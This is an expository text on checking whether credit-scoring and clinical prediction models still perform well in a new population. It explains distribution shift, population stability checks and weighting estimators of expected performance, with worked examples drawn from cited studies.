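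The mortgage model had an AUC of 0.785 on mortgage borrowers and 0.702 on personal-loan borrowers. A model built on personal-loan borrowers reached only 0.677 on that group. A bank that saw only the drop from 0.785 to 0.702 might have replaced the mortgage model with a worse one. But Panyagometh had trouble building the personal-loan model, so a better local model might have beaten the mortgage model.

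In *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026) compared models built on one Brazilian bank's loans to small businesses with models built on all banks' loans. Two of the four researchers work at Brazil's central bank, which holds loan records for the whole financial system. The study covered the five largest banks, plus a sixth group made up of the rest, at eight dates from 2014 to 2017. It judged each model by the correlation between its predictions and actual defaults.

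On the loans used to build the models, the bank's own model outperformed the general model in 46 of 48 comparisons. It did so in 42 on other loans from the same date, but in only 26 on loans from 12 months later. One bank's own model was better in all eight of these later comparisons, while another's was better in only one. A bank therefore could not assume that a model fitted to its own past labelled loans would outperform a general one. As in the European study, the general model was fitted partly to the bank's own loans, so these results do not show how it would perform at a bank that was absent from the data.

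The inputs may also need converting before a model can run. In *Cross-Domain Behavioral Credit Modeling*, Didkovskyi, Jean and colleagues (2024) trained a model of company defaults on 2.9 million Italian records from the credit bureau Experian, for use on the Bank of Italy's credit register as well. Because the register sorts loans into broader categories, they had to merge some of Experian's finer ones and turn some counts into yes-or-no answers, which discarded detail the model could have used.

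### When the economy changes

A model can also become out of date at the lender that built it. *A Novel Credit Model Risk Measure* (Yoshida, de Genaro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of small-business loans in São Paulo that defaulted within a year rose from 1.8% in January 2014 to 4.3% in February 2016, during a recession. The rate also differed between lenders. In March 2017 it was 2.35% at one bank and 7.81% at another.

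Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, tested how a rise in the default rate affects a model's predictions. They trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 from LendingClub, an American online lender, and applied them to 293,057 of its loans from 2016. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.65 on held-back 2013 loans and between 0.62 and 0.66 on the 2016 loans. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted risks for the 2016 loans were wrong by seven or eight percentage points on average.

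For a lender with 3,000 loans, the same rise would mean about 700 defaults instead of the 470 it had planned for. Shifting every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale removed 64% to 93% of the error. Shoeibi and colleagues chose that amount from the 2016 default rate, which a lender making the loans in 2016 could not have known.

The ranking result is only partly reassuring, because an AUC of 0.65 is already weak and had little room to fall. The researchers also deliberately changed some of the 2016 labels to test whether their checks would detect a relationship shift. Only the largest change, which altered 9.2% of the labels, produced a clear response, and only in some of the models. A smaller shift could therefore have gone unnoticed.

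It is also uncertain whether borrowers had become riskier. The public data leave out loans that were still running when the data ended, so some recent loans on their way to full repayment may be missing, while those that had already defaulted remain. Shoeibi and colleagues say they cannot separate this effect from a real change in risk with these data.

Payment relief during the Covid-19 pandemic caused a different problem by changing what a default label meant. Many lenders let borrowers pause their payments. In the United States, the CARES Act of 2020 required lenders to report borrowers as up to date during an agreed pause if they had been up to date before it. A model trained on those months could learn that people who had lost their income were low-risk borrowers. Once the relief ended, the same people might start to miss payments even though nothing in their credit records had changed.

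This makes loans from the pandemic hard to use for testing. The 2023 Brazilian study avoids them by stopping at 2019. The Indonesian contracts run through the pandemic, but Kristiawan and colleagues give a single AUC for the first firm's whole period, which could hide a year of poor performance. The rise in prices and interest rates from 2022 was closer to an ordinary relationship shift, because the same income left less money for repayments.

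### Borrowers with thin credit files

A credit score can be less accurate for some groups even where it was developed. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) estimated the random error, or noise, in American credit scores as measures of borrowers' true risk. The standard deviation of this noise was about twice as large for minority borrowers as for others. Noisier scores rank borrowers less accurately. For example, if true risk has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 0.5, the score's correlation with true risk is 0.89. Doubling the noise lowers the correlation to 0.71.

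Blattner and Nelson attribute about half of the disparities they estimated in access to credit, and in how well lenders allocate it, to this difference in noise. They trace the noise mainly to the credit reports and much less to the scoring formula. A person with few past loans has a thin file, which gives any formula little information, so a better algorithm may not help much. Rejection can also keep scores noisy, because people whom lenders turn down do not build up the repayment record that would make their next score more precise. If most people in its new market have thin files, the invented lender should expect its score to rank them less well than it ranked borrowers in the source population.

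### Personality tests when a loan is at stake

Some lenders have tried to supplement sparse credit records with alternative data, meaning information from other sources. One source is the psychometric test, which asks applicants about their attitudes and habits. Developers often try out these tests on volunteers or existing customers, who have nothing to gain from a good score.

Dlugosch's *A Human Resources Approach to Entrepreneurship* (2016) examines whether results from those trials carry over to real applications. It compares the answers of 1,715 business owners in a trial with those of 37,489 who were applying for a loan. Scores for extraversion, conscientiousness and integrity roughly followed a bell curve in the trial but bunched at the favourable end among real applicants. In a separate study of 509 people, the models that predicted repayment differed between the two situations.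 Dlugosch concludes that a model built on trial answers does not necessarily work for applicants, but one built on applicants' answers can predict default among other applicants.

LenddoEFL, which sells the test, reports a similar experiment in one East African country in *Raising the Stakes on Psychometric Credit Scoring*. The company tested business owners who already had loans and others who were applying for one, and built a model from each group. Each model did much worse at ranking the other group. The company's explanation is that safe and risky applicants change their answers in different ways when money is at stake, and that only real applications reveal the difference. It also acknowledges that standard personality questions predicted less well among real applicants, even when the model was built from their answers.

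The company sells models built on real applications, so the finding suits its business, but Dlugosch's results point the same way. Validators can therefore get the wrong answer if they try to get local labels quickly by giving the test to existing customers and comparing their scores with their repayment records.

Such tests can still be useful. Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi, in *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information*, studied the same company's test with small-business owners in Peru. They found that it could lower the risk of the loan portfolio when used as a second check on applicants with a credit history, and that it could help lenders serve some applicants without one.

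### Scores from mobile phones

Phone records are the other main kind of alternative data. Lenders in Kenya have based loans on mobile-money use since 2012. Mwesigwa and colleagues, who did fieldwork there in 2025, report that 32% of adults borrow from mobile-money providers. Default rates on digital loans have reached 40%. Some borrowers change their SIM card or repay one digital loan with another. Both habits make phone history predict risk less well, and a model trained on data from a country where they are rare would not have learned to account for them.

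Björkegren and Grissen predicted repayment of small loans from call records in Latin America. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) calls their method directly portable to East Africa because phone companies there can supply the same data. A lender could therefore build or run such a model there, but the same phone habits may not signal the same risk in both regions.

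*Machine Learning Across Cultures* (2016) used phone records from Ghana, Pakistan and Zambia to predict who would start using mobile money, and found that models fitted to one population failed on others. This gives reason to doubt that lending models will work on new populations, but the evidence is indirect because starting to use a service is not the same as repaying a loan.

It is hard to test lending models directly on new borrowers when even the training data are missing. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) tests models that use only alternative data, such as the type of device a person owns and what they buy online, but its Istanbul borrowers are synthetic. The measured accuracy depends on how the researchers generated the data, so it doesn't show how well the models would work for real people in Istanbul.

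According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, Speakman and others launched a phone-based loan in an East African country that had no suitable training data, using data from another country in the region. This was close to the invented lender's situation. In *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, Speakman explains that reweighting the old borrowers was not enough on its own, because the new market had no borrowers yet and nobody knew what kind of customer would ask for a loan.

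The method compares all phone customers in the first country with those who chose to borrow, and uses the difference to estimate who will borrow in the second country and how they will repay. The estimate holds only if people with similar phone habits are about as likely to borrow, and to repay, in both countries. The lender cannot check the repayment assumption until the first loans in the second country fall due.

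## First step: checking how the new population differs

A validator can compare the inputs of the source and target populations before any outcomes are available. It helps to start with definitions, because a difference in units or in who gets a score will look like a change in the population in every later check.

### Comparing definitions

Most of this work needs only the developer's documentation and someone who knows the local records. The two invented cases raise different questions:

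| | Hospital | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a score | Every patient, or only those a doctor already suspects | Every applicant, or only those who passed an earlier check |
| When | On arrival, or once blood results are back | At application, or after the first instalments |
| Units | Glucose in mg/dL or mmol/L | Income per month or per year, before or after tax |
| Outcome | Which test confirms the disease | 30 or 90 days overdue, and within what period |

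A normal glucose reading of 90 mg/dL is 5 mmol/L. A model that expects mg/dL but receives mmol/L will treat healthy patients as dangerously ill.

Differences in how the outcome is defined are harder to see because they don't change the inputs. Default usually means three missed payments in 12 months (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*), but each bank's modelling team sets its own definition. If the developers counted borrowers as defaulters at 30 days overdue and the lender counts them at 90, the predicted risks will be too high, since many people who are a month late catch up.

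*Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model* reviewed models for traumatic brain injury and rated how closely each validation matched the original study. A validation was "moderately related" if the setting differed, such as a ward instead of intensive care, and "distantly related" if it used different entry criteria or assessed the outcome in a different way or at a different time. A validator can use the same ranking to judge how serious a difference is.

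### Missing values, codes and devices

Next, for each input, the validator lists the share of blank entries, the codes in use, the lowest and highest values, and the device or software that produced the data.

Missing values often carry information. Suppose doctors in the source population ordered a certain blood test only for the half of patients who worried them, and 18% of those patients had the disease, compared with 2% of the rest. If the new hospital tests everyone, a model that relies on whether a result exists will predict 18% for all of its patients, whatever their real risk. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls such changes in what staff record and when "clinical presence shift". The recorded data then show both a case-mix shift and a relationship shift, even if the patients and their disease are the same as before.

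Sometimes the fault is easy to correct. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a hospital readmission model that lost accuracy for some patients at a new hospital, apparently because the case mix differed. The two hospitals had extracted one input, on patients' encounters with the hospital, differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, case mix no longer explained a significant loss.

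Individual records need checking as well as averages. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that a single extreme laboratory value or default placeholder can produce a confident but wrong prediction. Such errors barely change an average, so the system should check each record against the range of the source data before it returns a score.

### Comparing distributions

Lenders usually compare populations with the population stability index (PSI). They sort people into bands, by score or by one input, and compare the share in each band. If e is a band's share in the source population and a is its share in the target population, the PSI is the sum over all bands of (a − e) ln(a/e). Here is the calculation for three score bands:

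| Band | Source (e) | Target (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | | | | | 0.241 |

The usual cut-offs come from a rule of thumb by Lewis, which du Pisanie and colleagues cite. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. By this rule, the change in the example counts as only small, although the share of high-risk people has doubled.

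The cut-offs do not depend on the number of people or bands. With ten bands, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time if there were 100 new records, but almost never if there were 10,000. The PSI is infinite if a band is empty in one population but not in the other. A validator can set a fairer limit by drawing thousands of random samples from the source shares, each with as many records as the new population, calculating the PSI of each, and taking the value that only 5% exceed.

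Very large samples cause the reverse problem, because a significance test then detects changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, while the PSI is about 0.0001. They suggest also reporting the overlapping statistic, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the worked example it is 30 + 30 + 20 = 80%, a figure that a manager can understand without knowing statistics.

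Lenders should compare each input as well as the score, because one input can raise the average risk while another lowers it by the same amount. But more comparisons bring more false alarms, and twenty independent tests at the 5% level give at least one 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, prevents most of these. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested the correction with five methods on census records over simulated 30-day periods, and found that it often caused the methods to miss real changes. In the same experiments, the PSI gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 records.

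### Telling source records from target records

Comparing inputs one at a time misses unusual combinations, such as young applicants with long credit histories. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes a membership model that compares all the inputs together. The validator pools the two sets of records, labels each record by its source, and trains a classifier to predict that label. An AUC near 0.5 on held-back records means the populations look alike, and an AUC near 1 means the classifier can identify the source of almost every record. If the AUC is near 1, the validator should find out which inputs are responsible, since the cause may be only a code that one source uses and the other doesn't.

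Debray and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts a blood clot in the leg. They had built it from 1,295 primary-care patients and had three other samples with known outcomes:

| Sample | Membership AUC | Patients with a clot | Model's AUC | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, primary care | – | 22% | 0.79 | – |
| 1, primary care | 0.56 | 16% | 0.76 | Too high |
| 2, primary care | 0.71 | 13% | 0.82 | About right on average |
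| 3, secondary care | 0.68 | 23% | 0.85 | Too low |

Sample 1, which most resembled the source, had worse calibration than the sample that least resembled it. The actual odds of a clot in sample 1 were about 40% lower than predicted. The model's AUC rose in the two dissimilar samples. Debray and colleagues expected this because predicted risks varied more in those samples, which makes patients easier to rank.

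Their membership model also included the outcome. A validator without labels has to leave it out and would therefore miss the main difference between sample 1 and the source, which was how many patients had a clot.

Vendors may refuse to release patient records. Debray and colleagues suggest that developers publish the mean and standard deviation of the model's predictions on the log-odds scale, so that a hospital can compare them with the same figures for its own patients.

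The classifier also measures overlap. Suppose the invented lender pools its 10,000 applicants with 10,000 source records, and the classifier gives 1,500 of the applicants a probability above 95% of being local. Odds of more than 19 to 1 mean that fewer than 80 source records (1,500 ÷ 19) resemble those applicants. At a default rate of 5%, about four of the 80 would have defaulted, too few to support any claim about the model's accuracy for this group. This overlap differs from the 80% in the PSI example, where every band had plenty of source records.

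### Why an alarm does not measure accuracy

Two earlier examples show that the size of a shift can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. When the lender's risky group shrank from half of applicants to a tenth, the PSI was 0.88, more than three times the cut-off for a substantial change, but every predicted risk stayed correct. When the hospital's disease rate fell from 10% to 2%, the share of patients flagged fell from 17% to 11.4%. The PSI for flagged and unflagged patients was 0.03, which counts as no change, but positive predictive value dropped from 47% to 14%.

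These checks can miss relationship shift completely, as in the earlier example of a recession that raises every applicant's risk without changing who applies. A low PSI should therefore reassure a validator only if relationship shift is rare.

### How often the relationship changes

Relationship shift, a change in how inputs relate to the outcome, seems to be common in tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, moved models between places and years using American census records, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to case mix and a part due to relationship shift by comparing the two settings on the kinds of cases found in both. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 moves. Relationship shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of these, though the paper's introduction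 gives 80%.

| Data | Move | Accuracy lost (points) | Due to relationship shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

The last row suggests that differences between time periods can come mostly from case mix, but this is only one example. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extended the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations and again found that relationship shift was the most common kind.

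*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) reached a similar result with a different method. Reweighting the source records to match the new case mix recovered at most 15% of the lost performance and sometimes reduced performance further. Small samples may have made the reweighting less effective, so case mix could still explain some of the remaining loss.

According to Liu and colleagues, people who look the same to a model will have different risks in different places if the model lacks an input that affects the outcome and varies between those places. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) points to unrecorded genetic changes and different standards of care between medical centres. Liu and colleagues expect less of this problem in image models, because an image usually contains most of the information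 needed to interpret it.

None of their datasets concerns diagnosis or loans, and because the 169 moves had already gone badly, they do not show how often an ordinary move brings relationship shift. By contrast, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found no significant relationship shift in fraud detection, although every model got worse over four successive periods. Such a test can miss a small change, but the result is a reason not to dismiss input checks.

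### Tests meant to flag only harmful shifts

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if it raises the model's average error too far above the level accepted at the start. Measuring error directly requires some true outcomes, so tests without labels need a substitute for that measurement.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement. Their method, D3M, works in three steps:

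1. Train the model so that it yields many plausible versions of itself, all consistent with the source data.
2. Draw repeated samples of source records and note, for each sample, the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main prediction.
3. Do the same with new records, and raise an alarm if the rate exceeds, say, 95% of the source values.

The assumption is that the versions disagree more about people for whom the model fails. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a model of death within 14 days among hospital inpatients. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and did about as well in later years, when D3M raised fewer false alarms than the ordinary detectors. They then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to mixtures with more and more patients of other ages. Its performance fell clearly, but the ordinary detectors also picked this up, so the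 benefit of D3M was fewer false alarms.

D3M was also erratic with few records. On heart-disease data from several hospitals, it flagged 69% of samples of 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. A test that trains a classifier to separate old records from new, much like the membership model, flagged 98%. D3M also uses only inputs, so, like the PSI, it would miss the recession.

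### When the population and the data both change

A new site often has both different people and faulty data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can produce identical drift. For example, a music service may record less listening because its subscribers have lost interest and will soon cancel, or because a failed link between two tables has filled their activity with zeros. When behaviour had changed, reweighting the source records estimated a model's F1 score (a blend of sensitivity and positive predictive value) to within 0.01. When the link had failed, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 if no change was assumed.

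Their remedy is to reproduce each known fault in the source data, where the outcomes are known, and to adjust for population change using only the unaffected inputs. If the invented lender's connection to the credit bureau fails for 30% of applicants, it can blank the same fields in a random 30% of source records and measure how much the model's performance drops. Leest and colleagues tested this on LendingClub loans with artificial faults in codes and scales. Assuming unchanged accuracy gave an average error of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for reweighting alone and 1.4 for the combined method. For the F1 score on the same loans, however, assuming no change was slightly better than the combined method.

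The size of a fault was a poor guide to which one to fix first. In one simulated week at the music service, a failed link affected a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have gained little. Three weeks later, correcting a change of currency units would have gained by far the most. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in a week when cancellations nearly doubled. The researchers knew which faults they had introduced, but a validator has to find them.

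### What the validator can decide

Some findings justify refusing the model because no later calculation can make up for them. The model may predict a different outcome from the one the hospital or lender cares about, need an input that nobody collects locally, or have been developed on data that include no one comparable to most local people.

The validator should repair faulty units, codes and links and then rerun all the checks, because a repair can remove a shift that looked like a change in the population. If the fault comes from an outside supplier and will take months to fix, the validator can reproduce it in the source data to judge whether the model is usable in the meantime.

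If a minority of the new population has no close match in the model's development data, that is a reason to use the model only on the rest. The lender could score 8,500 applicants and send the other 1,500 to a loan officer, and any accuracy figure it later calculates would apply only to the 8,500. Similarly, a hospital would not use a model developed on adults to score children.

Otherwise the validator can go on to estimate performance, though this does not yet justify using the model on patients or applicants. The hypothetical hospital has found that the definitions match and that the model flags 11.4% of patients, which is consistent with a disease rate of 2%. It can use the source sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, but only as assumptions.

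## Calculating expected performance from the source population's outcomes

The source population's outcomes show how often the model was wrong for each kind of person. If these error rates also hold locally, the validator can weight them by each group's share of the local population to estimate local performance without any local outcomes. Researchers call a result transportable when this kind of recalculation is valid.

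### Deciding what may differ between two places

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked when researchers may carry a result from one population to another. In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then:

effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

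Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula. Whether it is correct depends on why the cities differ. Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, skill matters only as a sign of age, and skill levels differ between the cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn earlier, the Los Angeles average applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the average needs adjusting. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so the researchers need outside knowledge of why skill levels differ.

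A researcher can write that knowledge down in a selection diagram, drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects and adding a square that points to every variable that may arise differently in the two places. Leaving out a square means assuming that the same process produces that variable in both. According to *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology*, an arrow from a variable into a square means that the people who collected the dataset chose whom to include partly by that variable. A lender does this when it records repayment only for the people it funded.

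Pearl and Bareinboim designed the diagrams for the effects of treatments, but the diagrams also work for predictions. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts cardiovascular disease from smoking and statin use. The new place has fewer smokers, and its doctors prescribe fewer statins, so a square points to each of these inputs. No square points to the disease, so people with the same smoking and statin use have the same risk in both places, and the predictions carry over. They would not carry over if another cause of the disease, such as diet, also differed.

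As a general rule, no square should be connected to the outcome once the inputs are known. For the invented lender, a square on income does no harm because the score already uses income. A local law that makes debts harder to collect would break the rule, because it puts a square on default itself. The rule also fails for the invented hospital. Its patients have the disease less often, so the square points to the disease, and a patient with the same symptoms is less likely to have it there than in the source population. This is prevalence shift, which needs a different calculation.

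With a new scanner, the square points to the scan and not to the disease. The image depends on both the disease and the machine, so the same image can mean a different risk in each place.

### Two conditions that make the calculation valid

For a model that is already finished, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, show that two conditions are enough:

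- Same risk: P(Y given X) is the same in both places, as in case-mix shift.
- Overlap: every combination of inputs found in the target population can also occur in the source data.

The argument uses the idea of a loss, a penalty for one prediction, such as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. It runs as follows:

1. The average loss in the target population is the average loss for each kind of person, weighted by how common that kind is there.
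2. Two people with the same inputs get the same prediction, so their losses can differ only if their outcomes do.
3. Under the same-risk condition, those outcomes are equally frequent in both places, so the average loss for that kind of person is the same in both.
4. Under overlap, the source data contain such people, so the validator can calculate their average loss.

In symbols, with the outer average taken over the target population's inputs:

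average loss in target = average over target X of (average loss given X in source)

The right-hand side contains no target outcomes. The argument doesn't assume that the model is good, so it works for a poor model too. X can also include variables that the model ignores, and often should, because the same-risk condition may hold only after the validator accounts for them.

Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable a prediction error modifier if the model's error varies with it. A different mix of people would not matter if the model were equally accurate for everybody, but it usually isn't. The source population's average error is then wrong for the new place, even when people with the same characteristics have the same risk in both places.

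### Three ways to calculate the estimate

Suppose the example lender has outcomes for 1,000 source applicants and inputs for 1,000 of its own applicants. The source applicants come from another lender that, unusually, knows the outcome for every applicant. A prediction is wrong if the score rejects someone who would have repaid or accepts someone who defaults.

| | Source applicants | Wrong predictions | Error | Local applicants |
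|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 40 | 5% | 400 |
| Older | 200 | 40 | 20% | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 1,000 |

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) compares three estimators of the local error. The number of target records is n.

One approach is to model the loss. The validator uses the source data to fit h(x), the average loss for people with inputs x, then applies it to every target record and takes the average:

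estimate = (1/n) × sum over target records of h(x)

Here h is 5% for younger people and 20% for older people, so the estimate is (400 × 0.05 + 600 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 14%.

Another approach is to reweight the source records. The validator fits a membership model to the pooled records, which gives p(x), the probability that a record with inputs x comes from the source. Each source record then gets a weight equal to the odds that such a record belongs to the target:

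w(x) = (1 − p(x)) / p(x)

estimate = (1/n) × sum over source records of w(x) × loss

Of the 1,200 younger people in the pooled data, 400 are local and 800 are from the source population, so their weight is 400 / 800 = 0.5. For older people it is 600 / 200 = 3. The estimate is (40 × 0.5 + 40 × 3) / 1,000 = 14%, the same as before.

Each approach fails if the model behind it is wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both:

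estimate = (1/n) × [sum over target records of h(x) + sum over source records of w(x) × (loss − h(x))]

The second sum corrects the mistakes in h. Suppose h ignores age and gives 8% for everyone. This implies 64 wrong predictions among the younger source applicants and 16 among the older ones, but each group had 40. The correction is 0.5 × (−24) + 3 × 24 = 60, or 6 percentage points, which brings the estimate from 8% back to 14%. If h is right but the weights ignore age, the correction is zero and the estimate is still 14%. If both ignore age, the estimate is 8%, the same as the source error.

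### How the estimators have done in tests

In simulated data where both conditions hold, the estimators work as the theory predicts. Steingrimsson and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 records each, in which both the outcome's randomness and the chance of belonging to the target population increased with the single input. A well-built model had an average squared error of 22.5 in the source population and 45.8 in the target population, and the weighted estimate of the target error also averaged 45.8. A model that wrongly left out a curved term had an error of 34.5 in the source and 66.3 in the target, and the weighted estimate was again equal to the target error.

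Morrison and colleagues used ten inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. They measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The score calculated from the source data alone was 12% too low. When one of the two supporting models was wrong, the estimator that relied on it was biased, but the doubly robust estimator was not. When both models were wrong, all three estimators were biased. With flexible curves in both models, the doubly robust estimate was about 1% off.

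The researchers then used real data. The source population was the CT-scan arm of an American lung-cancer screening trial, which had 25,825 participants with complete records, and the model predicted a diagnosis within six years. The target population was everyone in the United States who met the trial's entry rules, represented by 189 people from a national health survey. Trial participants were better educated and less ethnically diverse than the target population.

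| Estimator | Estimated Brier score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the loss | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates of performance were substantially worse than the score from the trial's own participants, so a validator who relied on the trial alone would have been too optimistic. Weighting gave the least precise estimate, as it often does, because it relies heavily on the few source records that resemble the target.

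The three estimates could agree and still be wrong, because they all rest on the same-risk condition and the survey does not follow people to find out who develops cancer. Morrison and colleagues therefore also split the trial into an artificial source and target, with known outcomes in both. The estimates came close to the true score, but the researchers had designed the split so that the same-risk condition held.

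### Sensitivity, AUC and several source studies

*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to measures that depend on who has the outcome. To estimate sensitivity, the validator adds up the weights of the source people who had the outcome and were flagged, then divides by the total weight of all source people who had the outcome.

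The earlier score, which sorts borrowers into groups with default risks of 5% and 30%, can be used to check the weighting. Of 10,000 source borrowers, half are in each group, while in the new market only one in ten is in the riskier group. The weights are therefore 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for safer borrowers and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for riskier ones. The score rejects the riskier group, which has 1,500 defaulters in the source, while the safer group has 250. After weighting, these count as 300 and 450, so the estimated sensitivity is 300 / 750 = 0.40, the same as the figure found earlier by counting defaults in the new market directly.

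To calculate the AUC, the validator pairs every source person who had the outcome with every one who didn't, and weights each pair by the product of the two people's weights. The AUC is the weighted share of pairs in which the person with the outcome has the higher score, with ties counting half. For the two-group score this gives 0.66, again matching the earlier figure.

The method can also use several source studies at once. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the studies' results, but the average may not describe any population that a hospital treats. Weighting the pooled records to resemble the target population avoids this problem. It also makes the overlap requirement easier to meet, because each kind of person in the target population needs to appear in at least one study, not in all of them. A hospital that treats all ages could combine a study of children with a study of adults.

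With several studies, the validator can also partly check the assumptions by estimating local performance from each study separately. The estimates should agree apart from chance. If they don't, some assumption fails for at least one study, though the validator can't tell which from the data. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the studies may all differ from the target population in the same way. For example, estimates from three American hospitals could agree with one another and all be wrong for a hospital in Ghana.

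### When the target population is only a summary table

Privacy rules or commercial secrecy may prevent the validator from putting source and target records together. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, need full records from only one side, plus a table of averages from the other. Their procedure has three steps:

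1. List the target's published averages, such as the share of women, the share of smokers and the mean age.
2. Find weights for the source records that reproduce those averages. Many sets of weights usually do, so take the set that is closest to equal weights.
3. Calculate the model's AUC or loss on the weighted records.

If the table shows only that 60% of the lender's applicants are older, the procedure gives the same weights as before, 0.5 and 3. Overlap fails if no weights can reproduce the table, for example because the table includes smokers and the source population has none.

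A table of averages doesn't show the relationships between inputs, such as whether the smokers are also the older patients. El-Hay and Yanover tested how much this matters in simulated data. The AUC was about 0.84 in the source and 0.73 in the target, so assuming no change would have given an error of about 0.11. Their estimates of the target AUC, from 5,000 records, were off by 0.011 on average when the relationships between inputs differed little between source and target, and by 0.043 when they differed strongly.

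The invented hospital or lender could not expect results this good. In the simulations, the inputs' effect on the outcome also differed between the places, which breaks the same-risk condition. The method still worked because the table listed averages separately for people with and without the outcome, which provided information about local outcomes. A published local study of the disease may include such a table, but a hospital without one can match only the inputs.

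El-Hay and Yanover also tried the method on British primary-care records. They trained models on some patients with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, to predict surgery or death within three years. They then estimated performance in patients of a different age group or, for models trained in England, in patients from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The estimates were generally much closer to the actual AUCs than the source population's AUCs were.

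A harder test used databases that other organisations held. Reps, Williams and colleagues had run published stroke models on women with an irregular heartbeat in several databases (*Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*, 2020). El-Hay and Yanover tried to predict those results from the British records and the published tables. For one score, the margin of error around the estimate included the actual AUC in three of six databases. In two more, the estimate was closer to the actual AUC than the British figure was, and in one it was no improvement. A validator could use such an estimate to choose between models, but not to promise a particular AUC.

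### Rare groups and mismatched records

Weighting becomes unreliable when people who are common in the target are rare in the source. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 source applicants were older, and the score was wrong about two of them. Each of the 10 would get a weight of 600 / 10 = 60, and the estimate would still be 14%. But one more wrong prediction among them would raise it to 20%. The effective sample size is a common measure of this problem. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is 500 in the original example and about 28 here.

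Validators often cap large weights to make the estimate more stable, but capping also biases it. With a cap of 10, older people count as a fifth of the local applicants instead of three fifths, and the estimate falls to 8%. Since the source error in this example is about 5%, the cap removes roughly two thirds of the adjustment.

The weights become hard to estimate when there are many inputs. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that reweighting can perform badly when the model of the weights fits poorly. Modelling the loss avoids extreme weights but hides gaps in the source data, because h will return a precise-looking figure for older people even if it was fitted to very few of them. The validator should report how many source records support each part of the estimate.

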